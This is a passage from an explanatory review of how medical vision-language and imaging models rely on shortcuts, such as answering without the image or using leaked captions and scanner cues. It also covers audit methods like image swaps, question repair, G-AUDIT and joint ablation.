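Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace part of the problem to the usual training objective. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores the image has an average loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

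*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the question alone makes one of two answers 90% likely, and the image always settles the matter. Using the image can then reduce the average loss by only 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the question left both answers equally likely. Questions with predictable answers therefore give a model little reason to learn from images. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never teaches a model how to respond to them.

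As a remedy, the researchers first trained the models to match questions with the right images. They then presented each training question with four images: the right one, a blank, a wrong image of the same kind and one of a different kind. The models learned to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others. Across ten openly available models, the rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

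The training also made the models sometimes refuse valid images. In four training runs of one model, the refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Most of the remaining unsupported answers involved a wrong image of the right kind, as would happen if a hospital system attached another patient's chest X-ray. The training does not address a false note accompanying the correct image, because the model learns to decline only when the image is blank or wrong.

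## Audits that swap images or repair questions

If an auditor swaps the image and the model's answer changes, the model may be responding to the disease, or it may be so unstable that any new image would have changed its answer. Restrepo's team could not tell which, because they only swapped images between patients with opposite labels. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison that changes the image but not the correct answer.

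In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues ran both kinds of swap on eight openly available systems. Five receive a chest X-ray and a question. Two are language models that receive only the question, as a control for how well a model can answer from the wording alone. The eighth is a simple classifier that receives only the X-ray.

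The test has 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,400 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present, and the answer is yes for 650. Another 452 ask the same about films on which radiologists have drawn a box around the finding, so the answer is always yes. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report, usually with a deliberate error, accurately describes the film.

### Same label, opposite label

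For the 1,852 questions about a finding, the researchers replaced each film with one from another patient with the same label, and separately with one from a patient with the opposite label. The question stayed the same. They then took the *N* questions that a system had answered correctly with the original film and calculated two rates:

*U* = (answers that stay the same after the same-label swap) / *N*

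*F* = (answers that change after the opposite-label swap) / *N*

They measure image use as *F* − (1 − *U*), the rate at which answers change when the label changes minus the rate at which answers change when it does not.

Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, kept 77.7% of its correct answers after the same-label swap and changed the other 22.3%, even though the label was the same. After the opposite-label swap it changed 53.6%, which is 31.3 percentage points more. Lotfinia and colleagues report a difference of 30.9 points because they calculate it only on the 1,180 questions that Gemma answered with all three films.

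Because the questions have only two answers, an unchanged answer after the same-label swap is correct for the new film, and so is a changed answer after the opposite-label swap. The difference is zero both for a model that always answers yes (*U* = 100%, *F* = 0%) and for one that guesses at random (50% for both).

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Unchanged, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference |
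|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-only classifier | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

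(The film-only classifier cannot read report sentences, so its accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings.)

The researchers sorted the systems by a rule they had set before running the opposite-label swap. The top four use the image, because their differences are clearly above zero. Mistral is unstable, because it changed about as many correct answers when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The last three ignore the image. The text-only models could not do otherwise, but LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received every film and answered yes each time. The groups were the same on 1,380 questions about films from a second institution.

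These verdicts apply to the copies tested. The researchers used a compressed release of Mistral and a converted release of LLaVA-Med, and checked neither against its original version. They also tested none of the leading commercial models, although the swaps would work on those models because the method requires access only to a model's answers.

Flip rates near 50% understate how well the systems perform, because they count only questions a system first got right. A model inclined to answer no about a finding gets the question right when the finding is absent, but must then answer yes when the film is swapped for one with the opposite label. Across all answered questions, including those a system first got wrong, the four systems that use the image answered correctly for 60% to 69% of the opposite-label films.

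The text-only MedGemma scored higher on the whole set than two systems that received the films. On the 452 films with boxes, it reached 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B, because it answered yes to 92.6% of questions about findings. Balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on yes questions and no questions, removes this advantage. On the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the film, Gemma-4-26B had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for the text-only MedGemma. MedGemma-1.5-4B beat the text-only model by only 4.6 points.

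Removing the film would have given a poor estimate of how much the models used the image. When the researchers showed Gemma-4-26B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-VL random noise or a photograph of a cat, the models answered no to every question about a finding. Their scores in that test therefore depended on this default answer and on how many of the correct answers were no.

### Covering the evidence

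Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the radiologists' box on the 452 films and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position in the chest. For Gemma-4-26B, covering the box changed 29.8% of correct answers and covering the control area changed 9.6%. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%.

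The film-only classifier responded most strongly to the swaps, but covering the box changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. Its only input is the film, so it must be using something outside the box, which could be disease elsewhere in the lungs, a tube, or the look of a bedside film.

Results from two radiologists who read 100 of the same films make this harder to interpret. Covering the box changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The boxes were also imperfect. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, and one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did. An unchanged answer after the box is covered is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

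On a balanced set of 200 films, the two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the films at a higher resolution, which may explain part of the gap. The main weakness of the systems that use the image was false alarms. They answered yes for 40% to 49% of the films without the finding.

A second set contained 80 films, all with the finding, chosen partly because models had struggled with them. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% on this set, while LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

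### Random swaps

A simpler audit replaces the image with a random one and does not control the label. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it to test whether rewarding a model only for correct answers makes it rely less on images. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, one on medical questions without images and one on questions with images. Each model answered 400 questions from four collections with the right image, a plain grey image, and a random image from the same collection.

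Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when a random image replaced the original fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The test cannot establish Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that the model ignored the image entirely for the other 60.2% of answers. A random image may have the same correct answer as the original, especially for a yes-or-no question, and a model that reads both images properly will then give the same answer twice.

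The number of changed answers can also understate how much a model relies on the image. On one collection of radiology questions, the original model changed 43% of its answers when random images replaced the correct ones, and its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. After training with images, it changed only 29% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by 17 points. The trained model may have relied on the image more and made fewer pointless changes.

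The results on PMC-VQA, the source of the training questions that included images, are more convincing. Training raised accuracy with the right image from 50% to 57%, but it raised accuracy with a grey image from 29% to 48%. Much of what the model learned from these questions evidently works without the image.

On microscope images, the version trained without images scored 56% with the right image and 65% with a random one. Zafar and colleagues take this as a sign that relevant images disrupted its text-based way of answering. But the test had only 100 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of random images to 5 points in favour of the right ones, so there may be no effect.

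### Repairing exam questions

An auditor can edit the question rather than the image to remove a suspected cue. Wang and colleagues did this with 7,706 multiple-choice medical exam questions from six datasets. They first measured models' accuracy with parts of the input missing. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% with the image and answer options but no question, and 29.7% with the options alone, compared with about 22% for guessing.

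These scores show that many items can be answered without the image, but not which cues make that possible. Wang and colleagues therefore grade the evidence in steps:

1. A rule or an AI model flags a suspected cue, such as a correct option that is much longer than the others.
2. Models can still answer the item when part of the input is missing.
3. Accuracy changes after a matched repair, a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the medical content and the right answer.
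4. Medical experts confirm that the edited item is still valid and that the cue is weaker.

Researchers made matched repairs for three cues in the wording of the answer options. They then tested 17 model configurations on the original and repaired versions of each item, running each version 20 times.

| Cue in the original item | Usual repair | Items | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
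| The correct option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.6 |
| Only the correct option specifies something like a location, direction or range | Reword wrong options in a similar form | 101 | −4.8 |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "only" | Replace the absolute wording | 101 | −3.5 |

If a repair lowered accuracy just by making an item harder, errors should spread across all the wrong options. After the length repair, models chose the lengthened options 9.5 percentage points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. The new wording might have made the lengthened options more plausible, so the researchers also tried the reverse edit. They shortened the correct option, left the others unchanged and showed models only the options. Models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often. In 21 pairs where the text had not changed,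 the difference was close to zero.

The experts judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs fully valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. GPT-5.4 wrote the edits and was also one of the models tested, so its small loss of 1.8 points on the length repair is harder to interpret.

This is good evidence that models use the length of the options, but length explains little of the overall score. The 306 repaired items are 4% of the collection, so a loss of 6.6 points on them would lower the overall score by about a quarter of a point. The 54.0% score without images must depend mostly on other things, including legitimate medical knowledge applied to the patient's history.

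#### Text, arrows and devices in the image

Wang and colleagues also looked for cues in the 13,940 images. They found leftover text in 5,645, arrows or other added marks in 4,970, and devices or treatment materials in 955. But text in the image revealed or strongly suggested the answer in only 65 items, and the researchers judged that just 15 of these could be edited without spoiling the image or redesigning the item. Of 1,347 candidate items with devices or treatment materials, they confirmed a shortcut in nine and called 48 borderline. They recommend leaving such items out because erasing a tube or a metal plate could damage the medical content.

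Arrows are easier to remove. The researchers used an image editor to erase marks from 200 items and compared models' answers before and after. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points for one Qwen3.5 model and 3.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, but hardly at all for GPT-5.4. Mentioning an arrow did not reliably show that a model depended on it. Qwen3-VL models mentioned or used the marks in 37% of their explanations, but their accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on average without them.

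In another 302 items, the researchers removed or neutralised social details in the question, such as the patient's ethnicity, occupation or housing. On average, this had close to zero effect on three model families and lowered Qwen3.5's score by 1.3 points. Of the study's edits, these come closest to removing a care-process cue from a note, but they mostly change details about the patient rather than about the care the hospital provided.

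#### A benchmark with fewer shortcuts

Wang and colleagues used three of the six datasets to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 items with fewer known shortcuts. Models score 5.2% on it without the image and 12.3% when given only the answer options.

Removing cues cannot by itself push scores below chance, which is about 20%. The researchers kept only 22.6% of 4,432 candidate items, selecting partly for difficulty and dependence on the image. Like the filter Asadi's team used, such selection can also discard items that models guessed correctly and keep items with misleading text. A model that played no part in the selection might well score higher.

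Accuracy on MedQA-MM is 26.6% with the full input, slightly below the 28.5% with the image and options but no question text. In 32 of 300 sampled errors, an AI judge found that the text had led the model away from what the image showed. Medical experts agreed with the judge in 92% of the 100 cases they reviewed. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the experts attributed 29 to problems with the item or its data. A low score on MedQA-MM can therefore reflect misleading text or flawed items as well as poor image reading.

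### Captions that contain the answer

The text can also reveal the answer directly. Some models outline a lesion in an image with the help of a short caption, which makes the outlines much more accurate on public benchmarks. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) traced where the captions come from. A typical one for a colonoscopy image is "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". A program chose the word "small" by measuring the same reference outline that is later used to score the model. It writes "small" if the lesion covers less than 8% of the image, "medium" from 8% to 30%, and "large" above that.

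This is leakage as defined earlier, because nobody in a clinic has the correct outline before the model draws it. It is also cross-modal, since a measurement of the image reaches the model through the text.

The researchers edited the captions one part at a time without changing the images. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. An empty caption lowered one published model's score by 9 to 25 points, depending on the test set. Captions containing only the size word for colonoscopy images, or only the phrase naming the affected parts of the lungs for chest X-rays, recovered 84% to 98% of that loss. Colour and shape mattered little, and the model outlined a polyp just as well when the caption called it a rock.

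Deleting only the size word or lung phrase removed 52% to 77% of the caption's benefit. That is less than the same words provide on their own, so the rest of the caption probably repeats some of the information. The lung phrases are a less clear-cut case than the size words because no fixed rule reproduces them, though annotators wrote them for the benchmark and checked them against the outlines. On breast ultrasound, nearly half the captions name the diagnosis, which accounts for part of the benefit there.

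Nataraj and colleagues then retrained the model on edited captions. When the training captions contained no size words, size words added later had no effect on the model's output. Models trained on full captions outlined lesions less accurately when given no caption, but this did not happen when the training captions left out anything that revealed the lesion's size. This fits the theory of modality competition.

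The leak can be detected without training a segmentation model. A regression on the caption's words alone explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion area on six of the seven test sets. For a fairer comparison, the researchers built a model that estimates the lesion's size from the image. It scored 74.6 on colonoscopy, compared with 77.2 for the published model, which used the leaking captions.

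### What a replacement film brings with it

Unlike editing a caption, which changes a few known words, replacing a film changes the whole image. Lotfinia and colleagues matched their replacement films only on the finding in question. They acknowledge that a model could respond to other diseases, devices or equipment features that tend to accompany that finding.

Suppose again that a hospital uses its bedside machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. A model answers yes whenever it recognises a bedside film, regardless of how the lungs look. It is correct for sick patients with bedside films and healthy patients with standard ones. After a same-label swap, the new film comes from the same type of machine 80% of the time, so *U* = 80%. After an opposite-label swap, it comes from the other type 80% of the time, so *F* = 80%. The difference is 80 − 20 = 60 points,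 higher than for any system in the audit.

If the auditor instead chooses replacement films from the same type of machine, this model never changes its answer. *U* becomes 100%, *F* becomes 0%, and the difference is zero.

Lotfinia and colleagues made a partial check of this kind. For 680 questions, both replacement films happened to have the same view as the original (the beam crossed the chest in the same direction). The difference for the four systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points on these questions, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. Those systems still passed, so the view cannot explain their whole response. The lower range is consistent with the view contributing, although the 680 questions may also differ from the rest in other ways.

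Matching on view removes much of the contrast between bedside and standard films, but leaves differences in scanners, tubes and other diseases. Differences between hospitals were not a concern in the main test, because all its films came from one institution. They would be a concern in a pooled archive like the one Zech's team studied, where a random replacement film would often come from another hospital with a different rate of disease.

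As a next step, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing the original film so that only the finding changes. This would keep the patient, scanner and markers the same, as long as the editing left no traces. Their questions came without clinical notes, so the swaps do not test what happens when the film changes but the word "portable" stays in the text.

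## Audits of the dataset and of what a model has encoded

An image swap changes many cues at once, so it may not show which one a model uses. Other audits start with a list of recorded attributes, such as the scanner or the year, and estimate which ones a model could exploit. Auditors can do this with the dataset before anyone trains a model, or with a trained model's internal representation.

### Utility and detectability

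Drenkow and colleagues developed a dataset audit called G-AUDIT at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. They released a preprint in 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). In the article's example, skin photographs come from two clinics with different cancer rates, so the type of camera or the rulers in one clinic's pictures could hint at the diagnosis.

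G-AUDIT scores each attribute on utility and detectability, the two properties that the photoacoustic study separated. Let *A* be the attribute, *Y* the label and *X* the input, such as a photograph. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label:

*I*(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Calculating utility requires only a table of attributes and labels. Suppose half of the patients are sick and a yes-or-no attribute matches the label for 63% of all patients. Its utility is 0.05 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect match. A utility this small can still matter, because the weakest imbalance at which Bender's team saw bias in photoacoustic images (a phi of 0.25) also corresponds to about 0.05 bits.

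To measure detectability, the auditor divides the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one part to predict *A* from *X*, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every record a prediction, *Â*, from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is how much information *Â* carries about *A*. G-AUDIT rescales both scores to make attributes comparable.

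A feature can act as a shortcut only if it predicts the disease and is detectable in the model's input. An image model cannot use the scanner as a shortcut if the scanner leaves no trace in the image, even when scanner choice correlates with the disease. A visible watermark unrelated to the disease does not help the model predict it.

Detectability is hard to measure because a network may infer the attribute from the disease. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method for images. They labelled some skin photographs as having an artefact that wasn't there, and did so more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to find the artefact did well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. Within each diagnosis, the mutual information between the labels and the networks' predictions, *I*(*A*; *Â* | *Y*), was indistinguishable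 from zero.

This correction did not hide real artefacts. The corrected score for added noise was at least 0.997 out of 1 until the noise became very faint. The method classified 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and bias strength as visible. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks.

G-AUDIT instead makes the correction by training a separate network for each value of the label. According to the preprint, it then pools all the predictions before measuring the information, which could bring the problem back. If one network learns only that most sick patients had a bedside film, and another that most healthy patients did not, their pooled predictions will look informative even if the films are blank. Training each network on equal numbers of patients with and without the attribute should prevent this, as would measuring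 the information within each label.

The correction is wrong for some tasks. A disease changes the image, but in a task such as predicting death, the label comes after the input. Comparing only patients who died can create a false association. For example, if trauma and disease are unrelated but both can kill, then among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore skip the correction for such tasks.

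Both scores predicted harm in Pavlak and colleagues' experiments with planted artefacts. Diagnostic networks lost more AUC when the artefact had higher utility and the test data reversed its link with malignancy. Among artefacts of equal utility, more detectable ones generally caused larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80.

### Estimating the worst-case loss

A utility of 0.05 doesn't tell a developer how much performance is at stake. G-AUDIT has an optional step that converts utility into a loss of AUC, using a synthetic attribute:

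1. The auditor creates a yes-or-no attribute that initially equals the label, then reverses it for a random selection of records. Reversing more records lowers its utility.
2. The auditor adds an unmistakable sign of the attribute to each input, such as a watermark, an extra word or an extra column.
3. A model trains on these records to predict the label.
4. The auditor tests the model on new records with the same association, then on records where the sign always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC is the worst-case loss.

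The auditor repeats this with different numbers of reversed records to plot loss against utility. The curve can then be used to find the loss at each real attribute's utility.

The actual loss from one attribute will often be smaller, because real attributes are harder to detect and a new hospital is unlikely to reverse the association completely. But Drenkow and colleagues call the figure only an approximate upper bound, and it covers one attribute at a time. If several attributes are signs of the same camera, a model that combines them may recognise the camera better than it could from any one of them.

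### Results in images, notes and tables

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
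| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size ranked above age and sex on both measures. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, so the networks could not use the original size directly. The networks probably detected the camera or clinic that tended to produce images of that size. The worst-case loss for these three attributes was about 0.2 AUC.

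Age was a useful predictor of the label but hard to recover from the image, while skin colour was fairly easy to recover but unrelated to the label. However, Pavlak and colleagues had ranked skin colour as the second most concerning attribute in another skin image dataset, after the source of the data. An attribute that an audit finds to be low-risk in one dataset may therefore still be a concern in another.

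The second application used 5,201 short passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. Each passage contained a trigger word with ten words on either side, and the task was to decide whether the wording stigmatised the patient. For example, "the patient claims" can imply doubt, while "the patient's claims were denied" may refer to insurance. Clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for passages about compliance and about appearance or demeanour, but not for passages about credibility.

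A model that relies on specialty can still treat groups of patients differently. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the credibility task, every attribute had fairly low utility, but sex was easier to detect than any attribute in the other two tasks.

The third application was to a table of 34,386 intensive-care patients from an older version of MIMIC, with 40 features for predicting death. A large proportion of the most detectable attributes were missing values. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also easy to detect. Some attributes had a worst-case loss of about 0.2 AUC, assuming a model could detect them perfectly.

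High detectability is less surprising in a table than in an image because a column may contain the attribute itself. A ventilator is also real evidence that a patient is very ill. The scores cannot distinguish such evidence from a shortcut, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the clinical task.

### A cue in two inputs

Each of the three applications used a single modality, so none measured whether a cue in one input is repeated in another. Mehda and colleagues warn that image-only and text-only audits are not designed to find failures that arise from how the two modalities interact. G-AUDIT could be extended to find these failures. The extension proposed below is not part of the published method.

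Utility would stay the same, because it depends only on the attribute and the label. Detectability would need more than one score. If *F* is the film and *N* the note, the auditor would measure:

- *I*(*A*; *F* | *Y*), what the film alone reveals about the attribute
- *I*(*A*; *N* | *Y*), what the note alone reveals
- *I*(*A*; *F*, *N* | *Y*), what both reveal together
- *I*(*A*; *N* | *F*, *Y*), what the note adds once the film is known, which equals the third score minus the first

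Subtracting the note's score from the joint score likewise gives what the film adds to the note.

Suppose again that a hospital uses its bedside machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without pneumonia. Within each group, the uncertainty about which machine was used is 0.72 bits. The first row of the table assumes that the film and the note each identify the machine correctly for 80% of patients, with independent errors. The second row assumes that the film always identifies it correctly.

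| Attribute and how the inputs reveal it | Film | Note | Both | Note, given film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine; film and note each 80% accurate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Machine; film perfect, note 80% accurate | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Short delay; only the two times together reveal it | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

In the first row, deleting every mention of the machine from the notes would lower its joint detectability from 0.32 to 0.18 bits. In the second row, the same deletion would make no difference, even though separate audits would flag both the notes and the films. If the developer instead removed the machine's traces from the films, the notes would still contain 0.18 bits of information about the machine.

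The third row concerns a different attribute, whether staff took the film within an hour of the order. Suppose they met that limit for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, regardless of the time of day. The note contains the time of the order, and the film has the time of the exposure printed in a corner. Neither time alone reveals the delay, so separate audits of the note and the film would score it at zero. A fused model could subtract one time from the other and use the result as a shortcut.

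The auditor would train one network on films, one on notes and one on both, using only patients who have both. The joint network might learn from one input and neglect the other, as the theory of modality competition predicts. A joint score below the film-only score would suggest this, because adding a note cannot reduce the information available. Each network may also miss some of the information in its input, so the difference between two scores is only an estimate of the difference in information.

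### Testing whether a model uses an attribute

The main objection to measuring what a model has encoded is that even a perfect detectability score does not show that the model uses the attribute. A model may encode a patient's age because age changes the appearance of the bones, but still base its diagnosis on the lungs.

Researchers usually measure what a model has encoded with a probe like those Pedersen's team attached to MedCLIP, but trained to predict an attribute instead of a disease. Drenkow and colleagues probed an intensive-care model and found that the attributes it encoded most clearly were generally those that were highly detectable in the dataset. Rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of model they used to measure detectability. A dataset audit can therefore predict fairly well which attributes a model will encode, but it can't predict which of them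 the model will use.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) addressed the objection in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by varying how strongly networks encoded an attribute. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and gave each a second output that predicted the patient's age. By adjusting this output's influence on training, they pushed the shared layers to retain or discard information about age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings.

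Brown and colleagues measured how well a probe could predict age from each of 125 networks, and how much each network's rates of correct and false detections varied with age. If the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, age is probably acting as a shortcut. Because age can also be legitimate evidence of disease, they define a shortcut as an effect that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

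They repeated the test on training data with a larger or smaller age difference between patients with and without the condition, then applied it to other tasks. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

| Task and attribute | Difference in average age | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
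| Fluid, age: original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid, age: larger age difference | 11.2 years | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid, age: balanced data | About 0 | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | – | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | No |

The results for fluid also show that a probe alone can be misleading, because networks that encode age about equally well can differ greatly in fairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained with the larger age difference.

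Balancing the data did not reduce the average AUC, which was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data. When the researchers kept the larger age difference and trained the networks to discard age, unfairness fell by about half and performance fell slightly.

Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where a model encodes age and performs unequally across ages for a reason other than a shortcut. The evidence for that is weak. The correlation of 0.18 was close to the 0.22 they counted as a shortcut for fluid, and its *p*-value was 0.07. They could easily have missed a small shortcut effect.

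The test also shows only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does. It requires retraining the model many times, which outside auditors of commercial models cannot do. A model that is fair at the original hospital may also be less fair elsewhere. Mehda and colleagues cite a study in which models that relied on demographic shortcuts looked fair on familiar data but became less accurate and less fair in new populations.

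The same test could work for a care-process variable, with the type of X-ray machine replacing age and error rates compared between machines. In a fused model, the second output would have to act on the combined representation, because if it acted only on the image encoder, the model could still learn about the machine from the note.

### Combining detectors on embeddings

Auditors who cannot retrain a model may still have its embeddings, or representations. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts. Most of the methods need only embeddings, labels and recorded attributes. Some are probes, while others look for clusters of patients or compare error rates between groups. The software counts how many methods flag an attribute, on the principle that agreement between different methods is more reliable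 than any single result.

The researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial embeddings in which they had shifted a few of the numbers for one group of patients. Five methods flagged a small shift and eight flagged a large one. But three of the eight also flagged every dataset with no shift, and four methods never flagged anything. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but missed the smallest shift.

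Cajas and colleagues then applied 13 methods to embeddings from two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert, six to eight methods flagged sex, depending on the model, and six or seven flagged age and race. In MIMIC-CXR, five or six flagged sex and five flagged age and race. They recommend excluding the three methods that always give a positive result. Of the remaining ten, three to five flagged a given attribute in CheXpert and two or three did in MIMIC-CXR.

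Even these adjusted counts may be too high. For race in MIMIC-CXR, five methods flagged the embeddings of the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO, including the three that always raise an alarm. A fourth, which analyses frequencies, flagged every artificial dataset without a shift when the embeddings had 512 dimensions, and RAD-DINO's have 768. That leaves only the clustering method, so the evidence of agreement is weak.

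Probes detected sex in most of the models but did not detect race in any. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race in a more complex form that a simple probe cannot find. This is plausible because networks can predict race from X-rays, but the other methods' flags could also be false positives. Grouping patients in MIMIC-CXR as white or non-white may also have hidden differences between racial groups.

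Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding an attribute in the embeddings does not show that a model relies on it, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate further. G-AUDIT's scores likewise identify which attributes to test. Of the three approaches, only shortcut testing changes the encoding and measures the effect on a model's predictions. Cajas and colleagues say their software could also analyse embeddings from models that combine images and text, but have not yet tested this.

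### Attributes nobody recorded

All three approaches work only if someone has recorded the attribute. None of them could have tested for chest drains in the NIH archive until Oakden-Rayner's team looked through the films and labelled the drains. An audit may still find an indirect sign of an unrecorded attribute, as when image size was a proxy for the camera in the skin photographs. But if a hospital records neither the machine nor anything closely related to it, the machine will not appear in the ranking.

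*ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes a general method that does not need recorded attributes. It searches a model's embeddings for components shared by inputs with different labels, since a feature found in both sick and healthy patients may be unrelated to the disease. Such a component could correspond to a pixel pattern that is hard to describe as an attribute. An auditor would still need to examine the images to learn whether it represents a scanner, a drain or something medically relevant, such as the patient's age.

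## Which audits catch a cue that crosses modalities

Most audits change or examine one input at a time. If the film and the note both reveal which machine took the film, such an audit may find little wrong with a model that depends heavily on the machine.

### How one input hides a cue in the other

Suppose again that a hospital uses its bedside machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. If the film and the note each identify the machine perfectly, the two together have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as either alone. An auditor who removes the machine's traces from only the film sees no change in the prediction, because the note still identifies the machine. Removing them from only the note changes nothing either. Only removing them from both inputs shows that the model relied on the machine.

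Removing one reading at a time misses less of the cue's effect when the readings are imperfect. With the 80%-accurate readings used earlier, two positive readings have a likelihood ratio of 3.25, whose natural log is 1.18. Removing either reading lowers the log to 0.75, and removing both lowers it to 0. The drops from the two single removals therefore add up to only 0.85 of the 1.18.

In the hip-fracture study, for example, Badgeley and colleagues added the image (AUC 0.78 alone) to the process variables (AUC 0.89 alone), and the AUC did not change (*p* = 0.97). If we judge the image by the effect of removing it, it contributed nothing to that ranking.

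A model that counts the same cue twice gives a different misleading result. If a late-fusion rule multiplies the two readings as though they were independent, each adds about 0.75 to the log evidence, for a total of 1.51 when summed before rounding. Removing either reading then lowers the log evidence by about 0.75, and the two drops add up exactly to the total. An auditor could conclude from this that the film and the note supply separate evidence, when both only identify the machine.

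### Removing or reversing the cue in both inputs

In joint ablation, the auditor removes the cue from several inputs at once and leaves the rest of each input intact. Removing the whole film and the whole note would be pointless, because any model fails when it receives nothing.

When a model has more than two inputs, it is worth removing whole inputs together. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) measure a model's reliance on an input by shuffling it among the test patients and recording the loss of accuracy. An auditor can shuffle a group of inputs in the same way. If a model receives a film, a note and laboratory results, the auditor can give each patient the film and note of another patient to measure how much those two add to the results. In a table of records, the auditor can shuffle the department, order priority and hour together. Shuffling one input at a time is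 less informative because, as Gat and colleagues note, the score approaches zero when any single input is enough for the task.

Removing a cue from a film is harder than deleting "portable" from a note. An auditor can cover the lettering, but the geometry of a bedside film remains. The auditor could instead find patients who had both a bedside and a standard film within a few hours, and substitute one for the other. A radiologist would need to confirm that the lungs had not changed between the two. The swap reverses the cue instead of removing it, which affects the result.

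| Machine suggested by the film | Machine suggested by the note | Likelihood ratio | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside | Bedside | 3.25 | 27% |
| No information | Bedside | 2.13 | 19% |
| No information | No information | 1 | 10% |
| Standard | Bedside | 1 | 10% |
| Standard | Standard | 0.31 | 3% |

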